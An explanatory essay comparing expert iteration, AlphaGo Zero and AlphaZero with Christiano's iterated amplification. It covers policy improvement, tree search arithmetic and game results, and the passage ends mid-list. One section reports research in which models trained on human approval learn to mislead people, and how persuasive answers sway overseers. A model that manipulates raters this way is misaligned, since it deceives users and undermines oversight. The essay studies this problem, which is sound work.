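# Expert iteration and AlphaZero as precedents for capability amplification

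## Two training loops and how they came to be compared

Expert iteration is a method for training a neural network to make decisions. A slow search runs the network many times to find better decisions than the network makes in a single pass, and training then teaches the network to predict those decisions. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go this way in 2017, starting from random play, and its successor AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

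Iterated amplification is a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for training AI on tasks that no one can score, such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy. It uses the same cycle, with a person in place of the search. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands those to copies of the model and combines the answers, and the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Christiano called it a "proof-of-concept" for this kind of strategy (*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, 2017). How far a Go program supports this claim depends on which parts of the cycle made it succeed at Go, and on whether those parts have counterparts outside games.

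### The vocabulary

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), who named expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. In the systems discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network. The value function of a policy, V^π(s), is the average final result of following π from state s onward. In Go, it amounts to an estimate of who will win.

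Imitation learning trains one policy, the apprentice, to copy another, the expert, by recording what the expert does in a set of situations and fitting a network to the records. The expert is normally a person or a fixed program, and an apprentice that copies it perfectly performs exactly as well as the expert. In self-play, copies of one model play against each other, so the model supplies its own opponents and practice games.

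Amplification means using a model many times inside a larger process that makes better decisions than a single call to the model would. Distillation means training a model to directly give the answers that the larger process reached slowly. Christiano's proposal also needs an overseer (H), a human or a stand-in for one, who splits the questions and combines the answers. Here, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its overseer wants, even if it does the job badly.

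### The loops side by side

Anthony and colleagues developed expert iteration on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with a chain of stones. Their expert is a tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. Each of the algorithm's four steps has a counterpart in iterated amplification.

| Step | Expert iteration | Iterated amplification |
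|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather cases | The apprentice plays itself, and the program samples positions from the games. | The designer draws questions or tasks from a chosen range. |
| 2. Consult the slow process | The expert, a tree search that uses the current apprentice, picks a move in each position. | H, with many copies of the current model A as helpers, works out an answer to each question. |
| 3. Train the fast model | A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. | A new model learns to give the same answers directly. |
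| 4. Rebuild the slow process | The search takes the new apprentice as its guide. | H takes copies of the new model as helpers. |

A single line of pseudocode holds the whole right-hand column:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

The formula is read from the inside out. The human H works with copies of the model A, a new model is trained on what they produce, and that model becomes A for the next round. Expert iteration in the same shorthand would be A ← Distill(Search(A)). In both formulas, only A changes between rounds, while the search code and the human stay the same.

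Expert iteration also differs from ordinary imitation learning in that its expert improves over time. According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice it is built from, which limits how much the next apprentice can improve, and on how close training brings the next apprentice to that limit. If the expert's decisions are no better than the apprentice's, the next apprentice won't improve, however good the training.

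### A Go position and a personal assistant

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, has one network that takes in the board and returns a probability for every move and an estimate of the current player's chances of winning. To choose a move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. In an invented mid-game example, the network gives 30 percent to a quiet move on the side and only 5 percent to a cut in the centre. The search finds that the cut captures a group of stones and concentrates on that line, so 900 of the 1,600 simulations begin with the cut.

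Training uses those counts as a target, shifting the network's probability for the cut from 5 percent towards 900/1,600, or about 56 percent. It also shifts the network's estimate of the winner towards the side that won the game. When a similar position comes up later, the network gives the cut a higher probability before any search, and the search can use its 1,600 simulations to explore what happens after the cut.

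Let H be a human personal assistant. Imitation learning first produces A[0], a model that writes emails and arranges meetings about as well as H does. Systems in 2018 were far from this level. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it is much faster, and H can run many copies at once. H asks one copy to find the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another to work out what the client should have for lunch and another to balance the client's budget, then uses their answers to make the remaining decisions. The team of H and the copies is Amplify(H, A[0]). It takes far more resources to run than A[0] alone, and it should make better decisions than either A[0] or H alone.

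Distillation then produces A[1], which reproduces the team's decisions in one pass. H goes back to work with copies of A[1], and the new team trains A[2]. Every copy does only what a conscientious assistant would do if asked, so the hope for alignment is that the team as a whole will still be working for the client.

The rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the game an external objective, meaning a measure of success computed outside the model in training. The assistant's job has no external objective, because no rules determine whether the team planned the client's day well, and H has to judge that.

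### The problem Christiano wanted to solve

The proposal began as an answer to the question of how to define the behaviour one wants from a very capable AI system. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) sets aside the two obvious answers.

One approach is to train the system to imitate people. This is comparatively safe because it keeps the system within the range of what people already do, but it also limits the system to roughly human ability. The Go researchers had met this limit in work unrelated to safety. Silver and colleagues remark that even reliable human expert data may limit the performance of systems trained on it.

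The other answer is to write down a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and let the system find whatever behaviour scores highest. This is reinforcement learning, and it removes the ceiling. AlphaGo Zero's reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which fully captures the goal of the game. Most human goals are harder to reduce to a number, and optimising an approximate measure can backfire. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of using users' reported satisfaction as a substitute for long-term benefit to society. The two usually go together, but a system that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Waiting for the true outcome doesn't solve the problem, because a policy's effect on economic growth takes years to show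 and a learning system needs feedback far more often.

Christiano avoided the dilemma by looking for a procedure that turns a given policy into a better one, instead of a definition of good behaviour. In the 2016 post's example, a person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the model A cannot answer. The person asks A how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person planned the questions and compared the amounts using only facts from A, and no one had to write a formula for what makes an answer good.

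Repeating amplification without distillation soon takes too many calls to be practical. If every answer takes three calls to the level below, as this one did, ten levels of amplification need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, calls at the bottom for a single answer at the top. Distillation keeps the number of calls down because, after each round, one call to the new model replaces the whole tree of calls beneath it.

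### Who influenced whom

Christiano's idea of capability amplification predates AlphaGo Zero, so it could not have been generalised from that system. In December 2014, ten months before the original AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, Christiano described a chain in which a weak agent, by thinking for a long time, oversees an agent slightly smarter than itself, which in turn oversees a smarter one. Christiano called this process "bootstrapping" at the time, and *Capability amplification*, dated 2 October 2016, mentions the old name while introducing the new one. By March 2017 Christiano had published the full cycle, in which a slow overseer trains a fast agent and many runs of that agent make a stronger overseer. An earlier scheme called ALBA had been one way of carrying it out. Expert iteration appeared two months later, in May 2017.

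The 2016 post does not mention AlphaGo. The closest it comes to discussing a game is the phrase "pick the winning move", which Christiano gives as an example of the simple goals that won't work for a powerful system. This omission proves little by itself, since AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol about half a year earlier and almost everyone in AI must have known about it.

The better evidence is that the 2016 AlphaGo did not contain the loop. Its policy network learned first from the moves of human experts and then by reinforcement learning, in games it played without search. The finished program used tree search when it played, but the policy network never learned from that search. Silver and colleagues report one partial exception, which they call an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero. In the version that beat Lee Sedol, the network that evaluated positions learned over several rounds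 from games played by the whole program, including its search. They had not published that detail before 2017, so Christiano could not have taken the idea from the published account of AlphaGo.

There is also no sign that Christiano's work influenced either group. Anthony and colleagues took their motivation from the psychological theory that human thought combines fast intuition with slow deliberation, and they present their algorithm as an extension of imitation learning to problems for which no good expert exists. They cite nothing by Christiano. Silver and colleagues place AlphaGo Zero in the tradition of policy iteration, a technique from around 1960 that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They also name a precursor that trained a policy on the results of a simple random search and then used the policy in the next search.

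The two game teams also worked independently of each other. According to Anthony and colleagues, the first version of their paper came out before the AlphaGo Zero paper but after DeepMind had submitted it. They describe AlphaGo Zero as an independent development of the same algorithm, trained with roughly 100,000 times as much computation. So at least three groups arrived at this kind of training loop within a few years. Christiano and colleagues later suggested that expert iteration and similar methods resemble dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing the answers, but with a neural network in place of the table of stored answers.

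The comparison dates from the week AlphaGo Zero was announced. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program on 18 October 2017. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) appeared in *Nature* the next day, and Christiano's post is dated the same day as the paper. Iterated amplification had already been proposed, so the game systems did not inspire it but gave it its first large working example. Christiano presented AlphaGo Zero as such an example and added that researchers could try out new amplification procedures inside its architecture.

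This order of events makes the example stronger evidence, because the similarity would not count for anything if Christiano had modelled his proposal on AlphaGo Zero. A team with no stake in the proposal showed that a loop of this form can start from random behaviour and surpass the best human players, even though the network's training target changes whenever the network does. But their loop used a tree search where Christiano wanted a human, and it used the rules of Go to score every game.

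AlphaGo Zero may still have influenced how Christiano explained the idea. In 2016 he expected to combine amplification with reinforcement learning, using the stronger process to help supply the rewards. His October 2017 post describes a "simplest form" in which the fast model just learns to predict what the slow process will decide, which is how AlphaGo Zero's network learns its moves. Christiano does not say whether the program prompted the change, and he may only have wanted a simpler presentation. The 2018 paper also trains its model by prediction, but says that many important applications would probably need a learned reward instead.

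That paper, which Christiano wrote with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, calls iterated amplification "closely related to Expert Iteration" and says the difference is that it lacks the external objective that expert iteration's search optimizes. The goal in iterated amplification is defined only by how the overseer breaks up questions and combines the answers, and the model has to learn that goal while learning to achieve it.

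## What it means to improve a policy

The slow process in either loop has to make better decisions than the fast model it uses. In Go, "better" means winning more games, but Christiano needed a definition that does not depend on a score.

### The definition from reinforcement learning

A policy improvement operator is a procedure that accepts any policy and returns a better one. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, define it through value functions. Suppose the procedure turns a policy π into a new policy π′. It is a policy improvement operator if, for every π that is not already optimal,

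V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s, and V^π′(s) > V^π(s) in at least one state.

This standard is demanding because it covers every state. A procedure that made a Go program much stronger in the opening but slightly weaker in some endgames would fail it, even if the program won more games overall. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked, because each does better than the other in some states. But the gain can be as small as one extra win in a million games from a single position.

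Most learning systems improve by greedification, which means shifting probability towards actions with higher estimated value. The value of an action, Q^π(s,a), is the average final result of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Oren and colleagues require that the shift never lower the policy's average action value in any state:

Σ_a π′(a|s) Q(s,a) ≥ Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)

There must be a strict gain in at least one state, unless π already chooses only the highest-valued actions. The most extreme improvement puts all the probability on the highest-valued action. Researchers call this the greedy policy, and *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) traces the word "greedification" to it.

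Greedification chooses each move on the assumption that play then continues under π, whereas improvement concerns the whole policy. To connect the two, suppose a player uses π′ for the first move only and then returns to π. By the inequality above, the expected result is at least as good as under π. The same inequality applies at the next position, so using π′ for the second move as well can't lower the expected result either. Repeating this for every later move shows that playing the whole game with π′ is at least as good as playing it with π. The argument requires the true action values of π, so the guarantee no longer holds when a neural network estimates them.

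### Policy iteration in two states

Policy iteration, Ronald Howard's cycle of evaluation and improvement, is easiest to follow in a problem with two states.

In state A, the action "safe" ends the game with a reward of 0.4, and "go" leads to state B. In B, "left" ends the game with a reward of 0 and "right" ends it with a reward of 1. The starting policy chooses "go" with probability 0.5 and "right" with probability 0.2. Evaluating it gives V(B) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and V(A) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

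| | Choice at A | Choice at B | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | go with probability 0.5 | right with probability 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After round one | safe | right | 0.4 | 1 |
| After round two | go | right | 1 | 1 |
| After round three | go | right | 1 | 1 |

In round one, the greedy policy picks "right" at B. At A, it picks "safe", which is worth 0.4, over "go", which is worth only 0.2 because the starting policy plays B so badly. Round two begins by evaluating this new policy. B is now worth 1, so "go" is also worth 1, and the policy at A switches to "go".

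Round three changes nothing, so the policy is a fixed point. A fixed point of any policy improvement operator must be an optimal policy, since by definition the operator strictly improves every other policy. Policy iteration is also certain to reach an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. Only finitely many policies choose a single action in each state (four in this example), and the method can't return to an earlier one because each is better than the last.

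Many learning systems take smaller steps. A common rule multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q(s,a)/η), where η controls the step size, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With η = 1, one round raises the probability of "right" from 20 to about 40 percent and V(A) from 0.3 to about 0.40. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) favours gradual updates of this kind, partly because value estimates contain errors.

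Repeated small improvements can also stall before reaching the optimal policy. For example, an operator might be greedy at A but take small steps at B. When the probability of "right" at B is below 0.4, the operator moves it halfway to 0.4, and when it is 0.4 or higher, the operator sets it to 1. Starting from 0.2, the probability goes to 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on. Every round satisfies the definition of improvement, yet V(B) never reaches 0.4, so the policy always chooses "safe" at A. For this reason, *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) proves convergence to the optimum only for a narrower class of "sufficient" greedification operators, which must, in the limit, put all the probability on the actions with the highest value.

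### Looking further ahead

Greedification chose "safe" in its first round because it looked only one move ahead. A player at A who looks two moves ahead compares three lines of play: "safe" for 0.4, "go" then "left" for 0, and "go" then "right" for 1. The last is best, so the player chooses "go" at A and "right" at B. One round of this deeper search produces the optimal policy, which took greedification two rounds.

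The difference lies in which decisions the procedure can change at once. If it can change only the choice at A, "safe" is the best improvement available, but if it can change the choices at A and B together, "go" followed by "right" is better. Oren and colleagues prove more generally that planning over a set of states does at least as well as one greedy move followed by the old policy. When the set includes every state, the best improvement is to solve the whole problem.

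In *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) analyse a search that looks h moves ahead and uses V^π to score the positions where it stops. They prove that this search is a policy improvement operator for every h. They also show that if each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ < 1, one round of improvement shrinks the largest gap between the policy's value and the optimal value to at most γ^h of its former size. With γ = 0.9, looking one move ahead may leave up to 90 percent of the gap, while looking ten moves ahead leaves at most 35 percent. As h grows without limit, the gap left after one round shrinks to zero.

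Each round also takes more computation. With 200 legal moves in every position, there are 40,000 lines of play two moves deep and 1.6 billion four moves deep. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that dynamic programming keeps the computation proportional to depth when the rules are known. But that requires working through every state, and Go has far too many. AlphaGo Zero's tree search, which Efroni and colleagues class as an approximate form of multi-step improvement, examines only a small part of the tree.

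Deeper search has a less obvious weakness, which Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, found later that year. Take a cautious policy that always plays "safe" at A and "left" at B, so that V(A) = 0.4. Looking two moves ahead recommends "go" and "right". Now suppose the learner adopts this advice only partly, giving each recommended action a probability of 0.2. Then V(B) = 0.2 and

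V(A) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36,

which is worse than before. The learner visits B more often without having learned to play there. Efroni and colleagues use a tightrope walker as their example, who does better to stay off the rope than to step onto it half-heartedly. They prove that, with a search of two or more moves, only adopting the new policy completely guarantees an improvement in every problem. One-step greedification has no such weakness, because each of its changes pays off even if the rest of the policy stays the same. The result matters for expert iteration, since a network in training usually moves only part of the way towards the search's choices.

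### Christiano's meaning of "better"

Christiano's 2016 post also compares policies situation by situation, but without a reward. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation they think might arise in practice. People's satisfaction replaces V, and the comparison covers only those situations rather than every possible state.

An amplification procedure must use A to build a strictly better policy, A⁺, within a time limit. Christiano suggests giving the procedure a day and A one second per run, which allows 86,400 runs in sequence and many more in parallel. The procedure can make copies of A that exchange messages, and a person can take part using any available tools. A⁺ may use far more resources than A, because reducing its resource use is a separate task.

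In the simplest scheme in the post, one copy of A thinks about the question and writes a hint, and a second copy reads the hint and answers. Christiano hopes the pair will be smarter than A alone because it has twice as long to think, and a hint only has to be better than nothing. This is reasonable to expect, but the hint scheme has no proof like the one for greedification with exact values, because such a proof would need a formal statement of what makes people happier with one answer than another.

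Christiano asks how far repeated rounds could go, rather than proving that every round helps. A policy C is reachable from A if a chain of policies leads from A to C, with each policy no better than the amplified version of the one before it. Every policy in the chain must also be runnable with limited compute, for example on a ten-layer neural network. He aims to reach every policy within that compute limit, starting from one that does nothing, whose amplified version is just the person working alone.

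An obstruction is whatever makes this impossible. Formally, it is a division of the policies into a lower and an upper group such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one as good as a policy in the upper group. The timid operator has an obstruction at B if "good" means reward at B, because a policy that picks "right" with probability below 0.4 stays below 0.4 however many rounds follow. An operator can therefore improve a policy steadily and still have an obstruction.

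In Christiano's own example, the obstruction is in the human. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn the function's value for a string is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and hear the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, it cannot find the value for a string of N + 1 bits, no matter how many copies take part. This doesn't matter if the values are merely random, because other random bits would work as well. But if the function encoded how to make accurate predictions, a system without access to it could lose out to competitors that had it.

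A more realistic candidate is the task of writing a textbook on general relativity using copies of a person who has never met calculus, each working for a single day. Perhaps no copy can understand the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. Christiano thought this sounded hard and left open whether any collaboration could do it.

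Under some mild mathematical assumptions, repeated amplification starting from the do-nothing policy also converges to a fixed point, which Christiano calls Ω. Ω depends only on the person and the procedure, and no number of rounds will produce an ability that Ω lacks. In the two-state problem, the definition of improvement guaranteed that the fixed point was optimal, but nothing guarantees that Ω is. Its quality depends on how well the person's way of splitting questions and combining answers works when applied repeatedly.

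*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes both loops in reinforcement-learning terms. Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero as taking a policy improvement operator and converging towards its fixed point, and he hopes to do the same with an operator that preserves alignment, such as letting the policy "think longer". But thinking longer is a policy improvement operator only if it never makes a decision worse, and the post does not argue for a claim that strong. One commenter on the post agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable.

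### A procedure that only makes answers more convincing

Suppose a procedure rewrites a model's answers to make them longer and more persuasive, but the same 70 out of 100 are correct before and after.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.7 both times and no question shows a gain. The procedure is therefore not a policy improvement operator, and an answer key is enough to establish this. But the definition accepts any reward, and if the reward is a reader's approval, the same procedure may well count as an improvement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human feedback raised people's approval of a model's answers but not necessarily the answers' correctness, and that people accepted wrong answers more often afterwards. With a better reward, correctness did improve and the model misled people far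 less. Showing that a procedure improves a policy therefore rules out empty persuasion only when the reward already measures the right thing, as winning does in Go.

Under Christiano's definition, whether the new policy is an improvement depends on what the judges know. People who see only the answers may well prefer the new, more persuasive ones, but someone who knows that both sets scored 70 has no reason to be happier with the new answers, and may be less happy because they take longer to read. Christiano clearly wants the informed judgment, since he rejects, in the 2016 post, systems whose actions merely look good to people. But his definition gives no method for reaching that judgment when people see only the answers, as they do on hard questions, where no one has an answer key.

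Experiments suggest that uninformed readers are easy to sway. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers (UC Irvine, 2025). Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came close to testing the hard case directly. They asked 320 people to judge whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't meaningfully change how often people judged correctly, but they made people follow the prediction more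 often, whether it was right or wrong.

These participants saw only one explanation and could not question anyone about it. An overseer in iterated amplification can put the same question to another copy or ask for the steps behind an answer, so the experiment probably overstates the danger for a careful overseer. It still shows how H could be misled, since H builds each answer from what the helpers supply. Suppose that, in the salt and sugar example, a helper had given a fluent explanation of why a litre of water dissolves 36 grams of salt instead of 360. H would have concluded that sugar is about 56 times as soluble as salt, and the next model would have learned to give that answer. A second helper could have exposed the mistake only if it had not made the same one.

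*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) describes a real procedure with some of the same faults. When a language model repeatedly refined its own answers without any check, they grew longer but not consistently better, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40 percent of the time. The results were more favourable when a judge compared each new version with the previous one and refinement stopped once it no longer helped. The judge discards changes it considers worse, which imitates the "never worse" half of the definition of improvement. If the judge favours long, persuasive answers, the procedure will keep those too.

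## Tree search as amplification in Hex, Go and chess

A tree search judges a move by the positions that could follow it, whereas a judge in a refinement loop compares one finished answer with another. In nearly all of the 1,600 simulations it runs per move, AlphaGo Zero calls the network once, on one new position. A fixed rule determines which position comes next and how to combine the evaluations.

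### One simulation

The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For every move a from a position s, it stores the network's probability P(s,a) for the move, the number N(s,a) of simulations that have passed through it, the sum W(s,a) of the evaluations from those simulations, and their average Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a). Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver and colleagues describe a simulation as having three steps.

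1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the simulation follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), then does the same at the next position, until it reaches one the network has not evaluated yet. U is an exploration bonus:

   U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

2. **Expand and evaluate.** The network takes in the new position once and returns a probability for each move and an evaluation v. Every new branch starts with N = W = Q = 0.

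3. **Back up.** Every move on the path gets one more visit, and v goes into its running sum, with the sign matching the player who made the move.

The constant c_puct sets how much the search explores. The exploration bonus is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. Early simulations therefore follow the network's probabilities, and later ones follow the moves' average values.

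In the earlier mid-game example, the network gives 30 percent to a quiet side move and 5 percent to a cut in the centre. After 400 simulations with c_puct set to 1, the side move has 250 visits and an average of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 20/251, or about 0.07. The cut has nine visits and an average of 0, so it scores 0.05 × 20/10, or 0.10. The next simulation therefore starts with the cut, despite its lower average. It follows the highest-scoring replies to a new position where the surrounded stones have no escape, which the network evaluates at 0.6. Backing up this value raises the cut's average to 0.06 and its score to about 0.15, so the following simulation also starts with the cut.

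When the simulations run out, the program picks a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count. For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts and the games vary. After that, τ is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move.

### Eight simulations by hand

A smaller example shows how the counts become a training target. The player has three moves. The network gives "block" a probability of 0.6, "capture" 0.3 and "sacrifice" 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, each move always gets the same evaluation: −0.2 for block, 0.5 for capture and 0 for sacrifice. A move without visits counts as 0. The bonus is

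prior × √(1 + total visits) / (1 + visits to the move).

With the extra 1 under the square root, the priors determine which move the first simulation tries. AlphaGo Zero's formula would give every move a bonus of zero on that simulation.

| Simulation | Score of block | Score of capture | Score of sacrifice | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | block |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | capture |
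| 3 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.17 | capture |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | capture |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.22 | capture |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.24 | capture |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.26 | capture |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.28 | block |

The search visits block twice, capture six times and sacrifice not at all, so the training target is 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The expected value rises from 0.03 under the network's probabilities (0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0) to 0.325 under the target (0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.5). The network had given block twice the probability of capture, and eight evaluations were enough to reverse their order.

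The search never tried the sacrifice in its eight simulations. With these numbers, it would first try the sacrifice on the 32nd simulation, when that move's bonus exceeds the capture's score. Even if the sacrifice won the game, the target from eight simulations would train the network never to play it. The next search would then start from an even lower prior and take even longer to try the move.

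AlphaGo Zero guards against this in its training games by adding noise to the priors at the root. Each prior becomes 0.75 times the network's probability plus 0.25 times a random share, and a few moves usually get almost all of the noise. If all of it landed on sacrifice, that move's prior would rise from 0.1 to 0.325, and the search would try it on the second simulation. When the noise lands on a bad move, the search wastes some simulations on it, but the poor evaluations soon outweigh the bonus.

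### Rollouts and a policy bonus in Hex

In the Hex version of expert iteration, the search could work before any network existed because it used rollouts. When a simulation left the tree, the program played random moves to the end of the game and recorded who won. The result of one random game is weak evidence about a position, but the average of many is useful. AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts and relies on its network's evaluations except where a simulation reaches the end of the game.

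Anthony and colleagues chose moves inside the tree with a standard formula called UCT, to which they added a bonus for the apprentice's policy π̂:

r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c_b · √(log n(s) / n(s,a)) + w_a · π̂(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

Here n is the number of visits and r(s,a) is the sum of the results of the simulations that went through the move, so the first term is an average like Q. The second is the usual UCT exploration term, which is infinite for a move with no visits, so the search tries every move at the root at least once and needs no noise. This is practical in Hex, where 10,000 simulations on a board of 81 cells amount to more than 120 per cell, compared with between four and five per point for AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations on the Go board.

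The weight w_a was 100, so the network's output dominated the search early and mattered less as rollouts accumulated. Once the apprentice network had learned to imitate plain tree search, Anthony and colleagues used it to guide that search and played the guided version against the original. The guided version won 97 percent of the games. Calling the network halved the search's speed, so for a fair comparison they also tested plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56 percent of games against the original. In Hex, then, adding the network improved play much more than doubling the simulations did, by roughly 600 Elo points compared with about 40, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

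Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that makes moves from won games more probable and uses no search. Both started from the same network. Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, and its results varied little between training runs.

The final expert iteration system added a network that estimates the winner. It played MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-built theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves, whereas the new system was given only the rules. The new system won 75.3 percent of games when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3 percent when MoHex ran 100,000. MoHex 2.0, which was not available for testing, was about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board, so the result does not show that expert iteration had beaten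 the best Hex program of the time.

### Results in Go

AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in about three days of training. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of that match, using four of Google's TPU chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

A larger network, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but had started training on human games. It had won 60 straight online games against leading professionals.

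The program tested each newly trained network in 400 games against the best one so far, with both using full search. The new network replaced the best one in generating training games only if it won more than 55 percent. An equally strong challenger would pass by luck about 2 percent of the time. The test measures the result of the whole cycle, so it also reflects anything the network failed to learn from the search.

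Silver and colleagues were surprised, however, that the program understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. A ladder is a chasing sequence that can cross the whole board, and its outcome may not be clear until the end. A plausible explanation is that the search rarely followed one line that far while the network guiding it was still weak.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

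AlphaZero applied nearly the same search to games with draws and less regular rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists several changes from AlphaGo Zero's training loop. AlphaZero drops the 55 percent test and continually updates one network, using the latest weights to generate games. It estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0, where AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning. It also stops using rotated and reflected boards as extra data, because chess and shogi are not symmetrical. Chess, shogi and Go share the same settings except for the root noise, which depends on the typical number of legal moves.

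The AlphaZero team trained a separate network for each game, then played 100-game matches at one minute per move against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo in less than two. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games, so training time is a poor measure of the total computation. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, according to Scientific American. This was a clear victory, but by a smaller margin than in the earlier match.

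Stockfish examined about 70 million chess positions per second and AlphaZero 80 thousand, but AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time. As in Hex, a good network made up for evaluating far fewer positions.

### When the search leaves the policy worse

Silver and colleagues call tree search a "powerful policy improvement operator" because, in Go with 1,600 simulations, its probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's own. The formal definition of a policy improvement operator allows no exceptions, but a small change to the eight-simulation example produces one.

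If block and capture are each worth 0.1 and sacrifice wins the game, for a value of 1, the network's probabilities have an expected value of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Sacrifice counts as 0 because it has no visits, so all eight simulations again go to block and capture. The target is worth 0.1 however the simulations divide between those two moves. The search has nearly halved the policy's value by removing a good move that it never examined.

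*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), an open-source comparison of AlphaZero-style programs, states that AlphaZero is guaranteed to improve the policy only if it evaluates every move at the root. Board-game programs typically run 800 simulations per move, which usually avoids the problem, but it becomes serious with fewer simulations.

### What the visit counts approximate

Grill, Altché and colleagues at DeepMind explained in 2020 why AlphaZero's hand-designed rule works as well as it does. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), they show that the visit counts approximate the solution of an optimisation problem. The solution is the policy y that maximises

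Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π, y)

The first term is the expected value of y according to the search. KL(π, y) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)) measures how far y departs from the network's policy π, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each simulation adds a visit to the move that most increases the full objective. λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so the search starts near the network's policy and follows its own values more closely the longer it runs.

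The solution is y(a) = λπ(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the original eight-simulation example, λ is 3/11, and the solution gives block 20.2 percent, capture 75.3 percent and sacrifice 4.5 percent. With 800 simulations and the same evaluations, capture would get about 96 percent. Any move to which the network assigns a nonzero probability keeps a nonzero probability in the exact solution, because the penalty becomes infinite as y(a) approaches 0, whereas visit counts are whole numbers and can be 0.

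Grill and colleagues give three reasons why the counts do badly when simulations are few:

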